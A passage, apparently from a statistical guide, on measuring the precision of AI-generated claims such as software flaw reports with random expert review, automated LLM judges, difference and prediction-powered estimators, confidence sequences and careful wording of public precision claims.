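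The contract should give the third party the right to publish the result, whatever it is, by a fixed date. The developer could ask the third party to withhold details that would help attackers, but not the tallies. The published report should describe anything withheld and disclose who chose and paid the reviewers, what they saw, and how many verdicts changed after an appeal.

Disclosure cannot replace the other rules. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* notes that most clinical trial reports already name their funders, yet sponsored trials still favour the sponsor more often than other trials do. Readers who learn that a developer paid for a review know to be wary, but not whether to lower the precision estimate by two percentage points or twenty. They can learn this from the back-checks, so those results should appear next to the funder's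 name.

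## Using an automated judge for the unreviewed claims

Expert review under these rules is slow and expensive, but another AI model could read all 10,000 software reports in a day. An *automated judge* is a model that gives a verdict on every claim, including those no expert has seen. Suppose a judge accepts 9,600 of the 10,000 reports, or 96%. Experts review a random 400 without seeing the judge's verdicts, with these results:

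| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 368 | 16 | 384 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 372 | 28 | 400 |

The judge and the experts agree on 380 of the 400 claims, or 95%, but that agreement does not validate the judge's 96% as the precision of the batch. The experts accepted only 93% of the sample, so the judge is probably about three points too lenient. The 96% has no sampling error, because the judge covered every claim, but running the judge on another million claims would not make it less lenient.

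### Why high agreement is not enough

The judge's bias is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, (16 − 4)/400 or 3 percentage points, while the agreement rate depends on their sum. If a team knew only that the judge accepts 96% of claims and agrees with experts on 95%, the share that experts would accept could be anywhere from 91% to 99%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when the agreement rate is r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. The bias can also differ between systems, so a judge with 95% agreement on each of two systems can reliably rank them only if their true scores are more than ten points apart.

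Even a judge that accepted everything would agree with these experts 93% of the time, because most of the claims are correct.

Economists who use language models to turn text into data have the same problem. Duan and Pelger write in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates* that these economists usually report how often the model agrees with human labels on a subset, then analyse its output as if it were correct, so the human labels don't affect the estimate. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals computed this way contained the true value at most 1.6% of the time. They also had 12 combinations of model and prompt rate the sentiment of news headlines. Each combination matched human labels 75% to 86% of the time, yet the estimated effect of sentiment on the next month's share returns ranged from 0.083 to 0.226. Correcting the estimate with human labels gave 0.312, higher than all 12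 uncorrected estimates.

### The difference estimator

The team can use the same 400 expert verdicts to correct the judge's figure. Let J be 1 for a claim that the judge accepts and 0 otherwise, and let E be the same for the experts. The *difference estimator* is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ J_i + (1/n) Σ (E_i − J_i),

where the first sum covers the whole batch and the second covers the random sample. In the example it gives 96% + (372 − 384)/400 = 93%. If the judge is too lenient, the first term is too high and the second is too low by the same amount on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

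All the chance error comes from the second term. The difference E − J is −1 for 16 claims, +1 for four and 0 for the other 380. Its variance is 20/400 − 0.03² = 0.0491, which gives a standard error of √(0.0491/400), or 1.11 percentage points. For the experts' verdicts alone, the variance is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651 and the standard error is 1.28 points. Without the judge, reaching a standard error of 1.11 points would take 400 × 0.0651/0.0491, or about 530 expert reviews.

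The experts' own figure is also 93%, because the judge happened to accept the same share of the sample as of the batch. Rearranging the formula shows what happens when the shares differ:

p̂ = experts' share of the sample + (judge's share of the batch − judge's share of the sample).

Suppose the judge accepts 388 of 400 randomly drawn claims and the experts accept 376. The expert reviews alone would give an estimate of 94%. But the judge accepted 97% of the sample and only 96% of the batch, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher share of correct claims than the batch, so the estimator lowers the figure to 93%. Correcting for some of this chance difference reduces the standard error.

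Survey statisticians have used this estimator since the 1970s. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, brought it to machine learning and extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas are identical for an average. The two approaches differ in what the interval is meant to cover. Prediction-powered inference normally treats the claims as draws from a larger supply, rather than as a fixed batch, which adds the variance of J, divided by N, to the variance of the estimate. Here that would raise the variance by about 3%.

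With the normal approximation, adding the judge raises the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound only slightly, from 90.9% for the experts alone to 91.2%. A team that needs an exact guarantee may gain nothing. A simple exact method uses an upper bound on the share of claims that only the judge accepts and a lower bound on the share that only the experts accept, each at 97.5% confidence. The resulting bound is just under 90%, lower than the exact bound of 90.5% from the experts' verdicts alone.

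When the judge and the experts never disagree, the normal approximation fails but the rule of three still works. If they had agreed on all 400 claims, at most about 0.75% of the batch would be claims that the judge accepts and experts would reject. Precision would therefore be at least 95.2%, compared with a lower bound of 94.0% from the experts' 384 acceptances alone.

### What determines the gain

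A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the totals had been the same but the judge and the experts had disagreed on 28 claims instead of 20, the standard error would have been 1.31 points, slightly more than for the experts alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ:

p̂ = experts' share of the sample + λ × (judge's share of the batch − judge's share of the sample).

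Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For a fixed batch, the best λ is the covariance of E and J divided by the variance of J, which is 0.0272/0.0384 = 0.71 in the example. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less accurate than an estimate from the experts' verdicts alone, because a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In small samples, error in estimating λ can cancel the benefit.

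With yes-or-no verdicts, tuning the weight amounts to post-stratifying the random sample by the judge's verdict. Experts accept 95.8% of the claims that the judge accepts and 25% of those it rejects, so the estimate is 0.96 × 95.8% + 0.04 × 25% = 93%. The weight of 0.71 is the difference between 95.8% and 25%.

Tuning multiplies the variance of the experts' estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ² is 0.30, so 400 reviews with the judge give the same variance as about 570 (400/0.70) without it. The next table shows how different judges would perform on a large batch in which experts would accept 93% of the claims.

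| Wrong claims the judge rejects | Correct claims the judge rejects | Agreement | ρ² | Value of 400 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 93% | 0 | 400 |
| 43% (the example) | 1% | 95% | 0.30 | 570 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.32 | 590 |
| 100% | 7.5% | 93% | 0.46 | 740 |
| 90% | 2% | 97% | 0.67 | 1,220 |

Two of these judges have 93% agreement, but one adds nothing while the other nearly doubles the value of the reviews. The judge with 90% agreement is slightly more useful than the one with 95%. When most claims are correct, a judge helps by finding the wrong ones, and agreement is a poor measure of how well it does this.

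### How many expert reviews to keep

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Jane Paik Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan how many human ratings to collect. A study that would need n\* human ratings without a judge still needs at least n\*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many items the judge rates. Suppose n\* is 200 and an earlier study estimated ρ² at 0.7. The minimum is then 60 human ratings. If the judge rates 400 items, Kim's plan uses 100 human ratings. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough, and having it rate more would save at most five of them.

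Extra automated ratings help very little when the judge is weak. If the goal is to match the precision of 100 human ratings used alone and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the number of items the judge rates from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. With a ρ² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

Kim warns that a pilot may overestimate ρ², for example because it was small or used unrepresentative items, and so lead the team to plan too few expert reviews. In the software example, ρ² depends heavily on the 28 claims that experts rejected. If the judge had caught eight of them instead of 12 and still wrongly rejected four correct claims, ρ² would have been about 0.17. A team that had planned for 0.30 would then get a larger standard error than it had promised. Teams can reduce this risk by planning with a low value of ρ².

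### The factor-of-two limit

The judge a team most wants to use is often no better than the system that produced the claims, especially when that system is the newest available. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge can reduce the number of expert reviews needed for an equally accurate estimate by at most half. Their result assumes that the experts review a random sample, that verdicts are yes or no, and that the estimator is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system.

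The best case for such a judge explains the limit. Suppose 7% of claims are wrong and the judge makes mistakes on 7% of claims. The judge helps most if it rejects every wrong claim, so that all its mistakes are rejections of correct claims. It then rejects 14% of the batch, and half of the rejected claims are correct. This is the judge in the fourth row of the table, where ρ² is 0.46. If both error rates fall but stay equal, ρ² in this best case approaches one half, and the gain approaches a factor of two.

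The judge in the software example is slightly more accurate than the theorem assumes, since it disagrees with experts on 5% of claims while the system is wrong on 7%. A more general version of the theorem covers a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1, and limits the gain to 2/ε. That limit is 2.8 in this example, but the actual gain is only 1.4. Most of this judge's mistakes are wrong claims that it accepts, which reduce the gain more than correct claims that it rejects.

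Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gains with models from 2023 and 2024. On a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. Both judges and the systems they evaluate have become stronger since then, and the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates.

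The limit does not apply when checking a claim is much easier than producing it. A judge that can run a working demonstration of a software flaw may be right far more often than the system that searched for the flaw. The judge has no comparably easy way to check a long proof without a formal version. The theorem also assumes that every claim has the same chance of expert review, but a team can give some claims a higher chance than others.

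### Sending experts where the judge is unsure

An expert verdict is most informative where the judge is likely to be wrong. If claim i has a chance π_i of expert review, the estimator becomes

p̂ = (1/N) [Σ J_i + Σ (E_i − J_i)/π_i],

with the second sum over the reviewed claims. Dividing by π_i keeps the estimate unbiased, and the variance is lowest when π_i is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on claims like i.

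Suppose the judge in the software example also outputs a confidence score, which divides the batch into three strata. The error rates below are invented, but they give the same total of 700 wrong claims.

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Share wrong | Reviews, proportional | Reviews, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident acceptance | 8,000 | 1% | 320 | 198 |
| Unsure acceptance | 1,600 | 20% | 64 | 159 |
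| Rejection | 400 | 75% | 16 | 43 |

Proportional allocation gives a standard error of 1.01 points. Neyman allocation reduces it to 0.80, so the 400 reviews give about as accurate an estimate as 1,000 random ones. Most of the extra reviews go to claims the judge accepted with some doubt. Concentrating on the rejections would waste effort, because they are only 4% of the batch.

The benefit is smaller when the judge's reliability varies less. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.8 in one group of 500 items and 0.3 in another. The best allocation needs 94 human ratings to match 200 without a judge, while a bad one needs 195. But by Kim's formula, the obvious design of sampling both groups equally needs about 101, so the best allocation saves only about 7%. Across the cases Kim compares, the saving is at most 12.9%.

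*Active* methods choose each claim's chance of review individually. A team can't observe the judge's errors in advance, so Duan and Pelger use disagreement among several models as a sign of where they are unreliable. Their procedure begins with a random pilot, then estimates how much weight to give each model and where labels would help most. In two of three simulated settings, it produced intervals about 30% shorter than those from human labels alone, and these contained the true value about 95% of the time. In the third setting, the models failed only on rare inputs. The pilot of 125 labels included too few of these failures, and only 87.6% of the intervals contained the true value.

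The same danger exists for AI-generated claims that every model accepts with confidence, so these claims still need a reasonable chance of review. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, one wrong claim found among them would count as 1,000, and a sample containing none would look misleadingly clean. Drawing each claim independently also makes the number of reviews unpredictable. In the software example, a plan for 400 reviews could produce anywhere from about 360 to 440. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) addresses designs with a fixed number of labels.

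### Estimates for small groups of claims

A correction that is right for the whole batch can be wrong for parts of it. Suppose the judge overstates precision by three points overall, but by one point for reports on web software and eight points for reports on operating systems. Subtracting three points from both estimates would leave the one for operating systems five points too high. Mozer shows that when researchers compare two groups using one shared correction, reviewing more items does not reduce this bias.

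Correcting each group with its own expert verdicts removes the bias but relies on few verdicts per group. Kawano and colleagues tested several remedies on 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 groups. They drew 10% of the questions at random, about 27 per group, and estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model in each group. Their predictor was either an earlier model's record on each question (correlation 0.31 with phi-4's results) or the share of many earlier models that answered it correctly (0.61). Every question already had a grade, so they could calculate the true errors. The table gives the average root-mean-square error over 100 samples, in percentage points.

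| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled grades alone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Difference estimator | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned and smoothed | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Smoothed, also using related groups | 7.2 | 5.9 |

With the weak predictor, the untuned estimator was clearly worse than using no predictor. Tuning fixed that, but most of the improvement came from *smoothing*, which moves each group's estimate towards the value suggested by the predictor's average for that group. The original estimate gets a weight of σ²/(σ² + d), where d is its sampling variance and σ² measures how much groups typically differ from their predicted values. The predicted value gets the remaining weight. Suppose 30 expert reviews give a precision of 80% in one field, with a standard error of 7 points, and the judge's average predicts 90%. If σ is 4 points, the field's original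 estimate gets a weight of 16/(16 + 49), or about 25%, and the smoothed estimate is about 87.5%.

A judge that is mediocre on single items can still predict group averages well. In a second test, Kawano and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5-nano predict users' satisfaction with responses from 21 language models. Its scores correlated at 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the averages of 63 groups. The tuned estimator reduced the typical error only from 2.5 to 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Smoothing with the judge's averages and with facts about the conversations, such as response length, reduced it to 1.5.

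Unlike the difference estimator, smoothing assumes that groups deviate from their predicted values in broadly similar ways. If the AI system is unusually weak in one field, smoothing will move that field's estimate towards the others and make its precision look higher than it is. A team that suspects such a weakness should review more claims in that field instead of relying on smoothing.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

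Another approach treats the judge as an imperfect reviewer and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, using its false acceptance and false rejection rates. Kim and colleagues did this in their study of scientific reviews to estimate how often two reviewers made the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to compare by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge similarity. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. After correction, criticisms matched in 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers and 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers.

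This calculation assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the 65,704 pairs as on the 164 labelled pairs. The published rates fit a labelled set of 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs, a much higher share of similar pairs than in the full data. The higher share doesn't matter if the error rates are the same in both sets, but they might not be if the labelled pairs were easier or harder to judge than usual. If the judge wrongly matched 4.2% of dissimilar pairs instead of 3.2%, the corrected figure for human reviewers would fall from 3.4% to 2.2%. The figure for AI reviewers would fall only to 19.9%, so the large difference between the two is much more reliable than the human figure.

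The judge's error rates can also vary within a batch. For that case, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a stratified version of its error-rate correction.

A team with a random expert sample has little reason to use this method. In the software example, the judge accepts 16 of the 28 claims that experts reject and rejects four of the 372 that they accept. Correcting with these rates gives 93% again, but the standard error is about 2.0 points, larger than with the expert labels alone. This is because the correction uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of correct claims in the sample itself. The method is more useful when the labelled claims come from an earlier batch or overrepresent wrong claims, provided the judge's error rates also hold for the current batch.

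### Conditions for the sample and the judge

None of these methods fixes an expert sample that someone chose by hand. Kawano and colleagues showed this for prediction-powered inference in a simulation of selection bias. Suppose experts had reviewed the 400 most clearly written reports, of which the judge accepts 392 and the experts 390. The difference estimator would give 96% − 0.5%, or 95.5%. That is closer to the true 93% than the experts' own 97.5%, but still 2.5 points too high, because the judge makes fewer mistakes on clear reports than on the rest. In another batch, using the judge could make the bias worse.

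The expert-reviewed sample must also represent the claims that the judge's average covers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) sets this condition for combining a survey with predictions for a larger dataset. Expert verdicts on one model's reports therefore cannot safely be used to correct the judge's average for a later model's reports.

The team should finalize the judge before using the expert verdicts. If engineers rewrite its instructions until it agrees with the experts on those 400 claims, it will disagree with them less often in the sample than it would in the rest of the batch. For models trained on the labelled data, Mozer describes a solution by Zrnic and Candès that splits the sample into parts and evaluates each part with a version of the judge trained only on the others.

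A judge related to the generating model may share its errors. Suppose 300 of the 700 wrong reports come from a misunderstanding both models share, and the judge passes all 300. It catches 60% of the other 400 and wrongly rejects 1% of correct reports. With the tuned estimator, 400 expert reviews would then be worth about 515 reviews without a judge. They would be worth about 750 if an unrelated judge caught 60% of all the wrong reports. The estimate remains unbiased with either judge, because the experts' random sample includes the shared errors in their true proportion on average.

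That protection disappears if a related model also supplies the reference verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), all the agents and judges came from one model family. In one test, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. Adding more judges may not help much, since AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers do.

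Experts can also make the same errors as the judge. Every estimator that directly uses expert verdicts estimates the share of claims that experts would accept, so the 93% still includes any wrong claims that experts would accept, and the judge's verdicts on the other 9,600 reports don't reveal them.

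## Reviews that continue while the batch grows

The bounds so far assume that the team fixed the size of the review in advance. In practice, verdicts often arrive week by week. An ordinary 95% lower bound has at most a 5% chance of being too high at one planned sample size. If the team recomputes the bound after every few reviews and announces it once it looks good, the chance that the announced bound is too high can exceed 5%, because the bound drifts up and down by luck and the team stops at a high point.

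The six plans given earlier for supporting a precision of 95% range from 59 reviews with no errors to 208 with five. Each is valid when used alone, but a team that tries them in order and stops as soon as one is satisfied has about a 12.6% chance of passing a batch whose precision is just under 95%.

This is an old problem in medicine, where it is called *optional stopping*. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would show a "significant" difference if researchers tested at the 5% level at equally spaced points.

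| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found much the same in simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. Testing after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, produced a false positive in about 35% of 1,000 runs. The same mistake is easy to make with company dashboards. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary intervals "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously watching a product test.

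Stopping because the money has run out does no harm, provided that nobody would have found more money if the figure had been worse.

### Planning the looks

If the team knows how many times it will look at the results, it can use a stricter significance level each time. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, Pocock's method sets the level at 2.94% per look for two looks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten. With five planned looks, the Wilson interval for 380 correct reports out of 400 is 91.7% to 97.0%, compared with 92.4% to 96.7% for a single look.

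Statisticians call this a *group sequential design*, and *Let Them Peek* (2026), a paper from Meta, applies it to product tests. The design adds little burden, but the team has to keep to the schedule. Pocock's survey of cancer trials suggests that this is hard. Researchers had examined interim results in 33 of 40 trials, and 22 of the 38 trials with a response about stopping rules had none.

### Betting against a candidate precision

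A *confidence sequence* removes the need for a schedule. It gives an interval after every review, and the chance that all of these intervals contain the true precision is at least 95%. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes and resume later.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such sequences from an imaginary game. Pick a candidate precision m, such as 90%, and start with one unit of money. Before each verdict, bet some of it at odds that would be fair if m were the true precision. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a large profit is evidence against m. After t verdicts the money is

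K_t(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m)),

where X_i is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and λ_i is the size of the bet, chosen before verdict i. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 5% if m is true. The team rules out m once that happens. The candidates that remain form the confidence sequence.

With m = 90% and λ = 0.5, each correct verdict multiplies the money by 1.05, and each wrong one by 0.55. The bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. After 380 correct verdicts and 20 wrong ones, the money stands at about 720 units, far above 20, so the team can rule out 90%. With this bet it can also rule out everything below 91.8%, which becomes its lower bound. The fixed-sample bound is 92.8%, so the freedom to stop at any time lowers the bound by one percentage point.

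The bound depends on the size of the bet. With λ = 0.1 it would be 87.2%, because the bettor wins too slowly, and with λ = 1 it would be 87.5%, because the bettor loses so much money on each wrong verdict. The guarantee holds for any λ that the team fixes in advance, but not for one it picks after seeing which works best. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend adjusting each bet based on earlier verdicts or dividing the money among bets of different sizes.

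Setting λ to 1/m stakes all the money on every verdict, so a single wrong verdict leaves the bettor with nothing. Each correct verdict divides the money by m, so a run of n correct verdicts rules out m when mⁿ is at most 0.05. This is the fixed-sample formula for a review with no errors, and for 90% it gives the same 29 reviews.

Sequential review saves the most reviews when the true precision is well above the target. With λ = 0.5 and a target of 90%, a team would typically need about 180 reviews if the true precision were 95%, and about 100 if it were 97%. If it were 92%, the bettor would tend to lose money at this λ, and showing that the precision exceeds the target would take smaller bets and many more reviews.

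### Sampling from a finite batch

Experts don't review the same claim twice, so each verdict changes what is left. For a batch of N claims, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace m in the bet on verdict i with

m_i = (Nm − S)/(N − i + 1),

where S is the number of correct claims among the first i − 1. This is the precision that the unreviewed claims would have if m were right. In a batch of 10,000 it barely moves: if m is 90%, then after 380 correct verdicts out of 400 the remaining claims would have a precision of 89.8%. In a batch of 500 it would be 70%, and the next few verdicts would test that severely. Once experts have reviewed the whole batch, only the true precision remains.

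For right-or-wrong verdicts there is also a method that needs no choice of bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, compare a starting distribution over the possible numbers of correct claims with the distribution updated by the verdicts. If every number is equally likely at the start, the rule is short. Keep a candidate number C as long as

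(n + 1) × (the hypergeometric probability of the observed sample if C claims are correct) > 0.05.

For the same 400 verdicts from a batch of 10,000, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Looks allowed | Result for 380 correct of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson interval | One | 92.4% to 96.9% |
| Wilson interval at Pocock's level | Five, planned | 91.7% to 97.0% |
| Confidence sequence, equal starting weights | Any number | 90.1% to 98.0% |
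| Exact lower bound | One | 92.8% |
| Betting lower bound, λ = 0.5 | Any number | 91.8% |

The two-sided sequence is much wider than the fixed-sample interval, and the team would need about 1,200 reviews at the same success rate to match that interval's width. A starting distribution concentrated near the true value would narrow the sequence, while a badly wrong one would widen it but leave it valid. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a sequence that is always tighter than this one. Pocock's method is still the better choice for a team that will look only a few times, on known dates.

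All of these sequences require the verdicts to come in random order. If 400 reports go out together and the easy ones come back first, the early figures describe easy reports. The team should shuffle the whole batch at the start and count verdicts only up to the first report that still lacks one.

### Risk-limiting audits

Election officials already use sequential checks of this kind, called *risk-limiting audits*. They examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that a wrong result goes uncorrected. The public dice rolls in Colorado and in Orange County, California, begin such audits.

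Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, run these audits with confidence sequences. A ballot for the announced winner scores 1, a ballot for the loser 0 and any other ballot ½. The announced winner really won if the average over all ballots exceeds ½, so officials can stop once the lower bound passes ½. In the paper's simulated audit of the Canadian district of Waterloo, where the Liberal candidate received 31,085 of 63,708 votes in 2019, about 160 ballots were enough to confirm the win over every other candidate.

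An audit of AI-generated claims can use the same random draw and stopping rule as an election audit, but usually not the full count. Election officials who doubt the sample can recount every ballot within days, whereas experts might need years to check 10,000 software reports. A team that runs out of reviews before reaching its target therefore has to publish the lower bound it has, even if that bound is disappointingly low.

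### When the batch itself changes

A confidence sequence allows the number of reviews to grow, but it assumes a fixed list of claims. Suppose the system files another 5,000 reports after experts have found 380 of the first 400 correct. Those verdicts were a random sample of the old reports and carry no guarantee about the new ones. The simplest remedy is to close the new reports as a second batch and sample them separately. If experts review 100 of them and find 88 correct, the estimate for all 15,000 is

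(10,000 × 95% + 5,000 × 88%)/15,000 = 92.7%.

Pooling the verdicts would give 93.6%. Reports from a new model version need their own stratum too. Otherwise the overall estimate can rise or fall just because one version produced more reports.

A report withdrawn because it was wrong should stay in its batch and count as wrong. If the developer withdraws 10 of the 20 reports that experts rejected, and the team drops them from the batch, the measured precision rises from 95% to 97.4% even though the system's work has not changed.

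Duplicates discovered late, however, should be removed from the count because they should never have been separate entries. If 380 of the 400 sampled reports are correct, and 20 of those correct reports turn out to repeat earlier entries, removing the 20 lowers precision from 95% to 360/380, or 94.7%. The team has to search for duplicates of rejected reports as thoroughly as for duplicates of accepted ones, and use the same rule each time to decide which copy to keep, such as keeping the earliest.

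When a verdict changes, the team should recompute the bound from the corrected list, even if it has already announced a result. If four of the 380 acceptances were overturned, the betting bound would fall from 91.8% to 90.5%, which would still support a claim of "at least 90%" but no longer one of "at least 91%".

### The rise on Anthropic's dashboard

In Anthropic's count of software flaws, the share of reviewed findings that were confirmed rose as review continued. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reproduces the totals for 22 May 2026, when reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 findings, or 90.8%. By 2 November, Anthropic reported 6,009 of 6,376, or 94.2%. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives 4,283 confirmed out of 4,476 added reviews, or 95.7%.

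If both groups had been random samples, chance could not plausibly explain a gap of nearly five points, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. But the May figures were for Claude Mythos Preview alone, while the November figures include other Claude models. Anthropic also assessed some of the May findings itself, but in its November description of triage it mentions only the outside firms.

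The firms choose severe findings first, so a change in the mix of severities may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In May, about 94% of the reviewed findings of medium or low severity were valid, so even reviewing only such findings would probably not bring the rate to 95.7%. However, the 94% comes from only about 148 reviews, and its 95% interval runs from 89% to 97%.

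The subtraction also assumes that the first 1,900 verdicts did not change. If Anthropic had since removed 50 of the 174 findings that reviewers did not confirm in May, there would be 4,526 added reviews, with a rate of 94.6%. Reclassifying the 50 as valid would give almost the same rate. Anthropic's list of changes includes no revised verdicts, and the three totals it lowered in November did not include the reviewed or confirmed counts.

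Garrity quoted a rate of 91.4% nearly five months after the programme launched in April, so most of the rise came after the end of August. A new model could cause this rise, but so could a new kind of finding or a change in the order of review. The two rates are therefore weak evidence that Claude's findings became more accurate.

A direct test would run two model versions on the same software, draw 400 findings at random from each, and give them to the same reviewers without saying which version produced each one. If the rates were again 90.8% and 95.7%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

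### Many subgroups

Dashboard visitors can filter the totals by four levels of severity, as rated by Claude, a security firm or a maintainer. That makes twelve possible subgroups, and splitting the findings by date or type of bug would add more. Reporting many rates creates the same problem as checking the results many times, because each rate is another opportunity to get a good result by luck.

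Suppose a batch has twelve subgroups, each with a true precision of 90%, and experts review a random 100 claims from each. If at least 96 of a subgroup's reviewed claims are correct, the 95% lower bound on its precision is above 90%. The chance of this is 2.4% for any one subgroup but 25% for at least one of the twelve. The highest observed precision among the twelve will average about 94.6%, so a developer that picks the best subgroup after seeing the results will overstate its precision by more than four points on average.

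The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. For twelve subgroups, each bound uses 0.05/12, or 0.42%, and the chance that any bound is too high is at most 5%, even if the subgroups overlap. With 96 correct claims out of 100, the lower bound falls from 91.1% to 87.7%. In the example, a subgroup would now need 98 correct claims to support a precision above 90%, and the chance that any of the twelve reaches 98 by luck is 2.3%.

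The correction combines easily with continuous review. In the betting game, the money must reach 240 units instead of 20 before the team rules out a candidate. For a subgroup with a true precision of 95%, ruling out 90% with λ = 0.5 would typically take about 330 reviews instead of 180.

The divisor has to include every subgroup the team would have been willing to report, even those it didn't. But a claim that *every* subgroup has a precision of at least 90% needs no correction. If that claim is false, at least one subgroup has a precision below 90%, and the test of that subgroup alone has at most a 5% chance of passing. Waudby-Smith and colleagues make this argument for elections with several candidates.

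A team can also name one headline figure in advance and present the subgroup rates as leads for further review. A fresh random sample from the most promising subgroup would then give an ordinary bound, because the team chose that subgroup before seeing the new verdicts.

### Snapshots, stopping rules and corrections

For the 10,000 software reports, the team could publish the following rule before the first verdict. Experts would review the reports in a fixed random order, and the team would update the betting bound with λ = 0.5 after each review. The review would end when the bound reached 90% or after 800 reviews, and the team would publish the bound in either case.

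Each published figure should come from a dated snapshot that stays available. A snapshot needs the size of the batch, the number of reviews and the count of each verdict, broken down by model version, along with the definition of "correct" used at the time. If a page shows only the latest totals, readers have to find an old copy or a news report to compare two dates.

A public log should list every change to a claim or verdict, with the date, the old entry, the new entry and the reason. Anthropic's ledger does part of this by never removing a finding's hash and by marking withdrawn and duplicate entries instead of deleting them. But Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first months, so a finding's stated reveal date was not the day it appeared. Recording the publication date as well would solve that.

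Reviewers should not see the running figure. Pocock advised some secrecy about interim results because they can affect how investigators behave for the rest of a trial. An expert who knows that the bound is 89.8% and that the review ends when it reaches 90% has a reason to accept the next doubtful report.

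## Wording a public claim

Most people who read a precision figure see it in one sentence of a press release, or in a journalist's shorter version, without the sampling plan. That sentence therefore has to state the conditions under which the figure holds.

### Four statements and the evidence for them

Suppose experts have reviewed a simple random sample of 400 reports from the batch of 10,000 and found 380 correct. The table lists four claims a developer might want to make, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

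| Statement | Evidence needed | Sound wording | Unsound wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| x of y reviewed claims were correct | Verdicts under a stated definition | "Reviewers reproduced the flaw in 380 of the 400 reports they examined." | "Experts have confirmed that 95% of our reports are correct." |
| At least L% of this batch is correct, with 95% confidence | Also a random draw, a verdict on every sampled claim and a stopping rule set in advance | "From a random sample of 400, we have 95% confidence that at least 92.8% of these 10,000 reports are correct." | "Each report has at least a 92.8% chance of being correct." |
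| The batch holds about K correct claims | Also merged duplicates and an interval for the total | "We estimate that about 9,500 of the 10,000 reports are correct (95% interval: 9,230 to 9,700). Experts have confirmed 380." | "Our system has found 9,500 confirmed flaws." |
| The system is L% precise | Also a fixed version of the system and a random sample of the situations in which people will use it | "On projects in this registry, at least 91% of version 2's reports are correct, with 95% confidence. We tested 40 projects drawn at random." | "Our system is 95% accurate." |

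The first statement is safe because it is true even if someone picked the 400 reports by hand. For the same reason, it gives no information about the other 9,600, but readers will generalise from it anyway. A developer that reviewed its best reports should therefore say so.

A lower bound should only be rounded down. A bound of 92.8% can become "at least 92%" in a headline, but "at least 93%" would be a stronger claim than the sample supports. Writers should also be careful with the word "correct", because the sample measures what reviewers accept. If nobody has tested how many wrong reports reviewers accept, "would pass our review" is more accurate.

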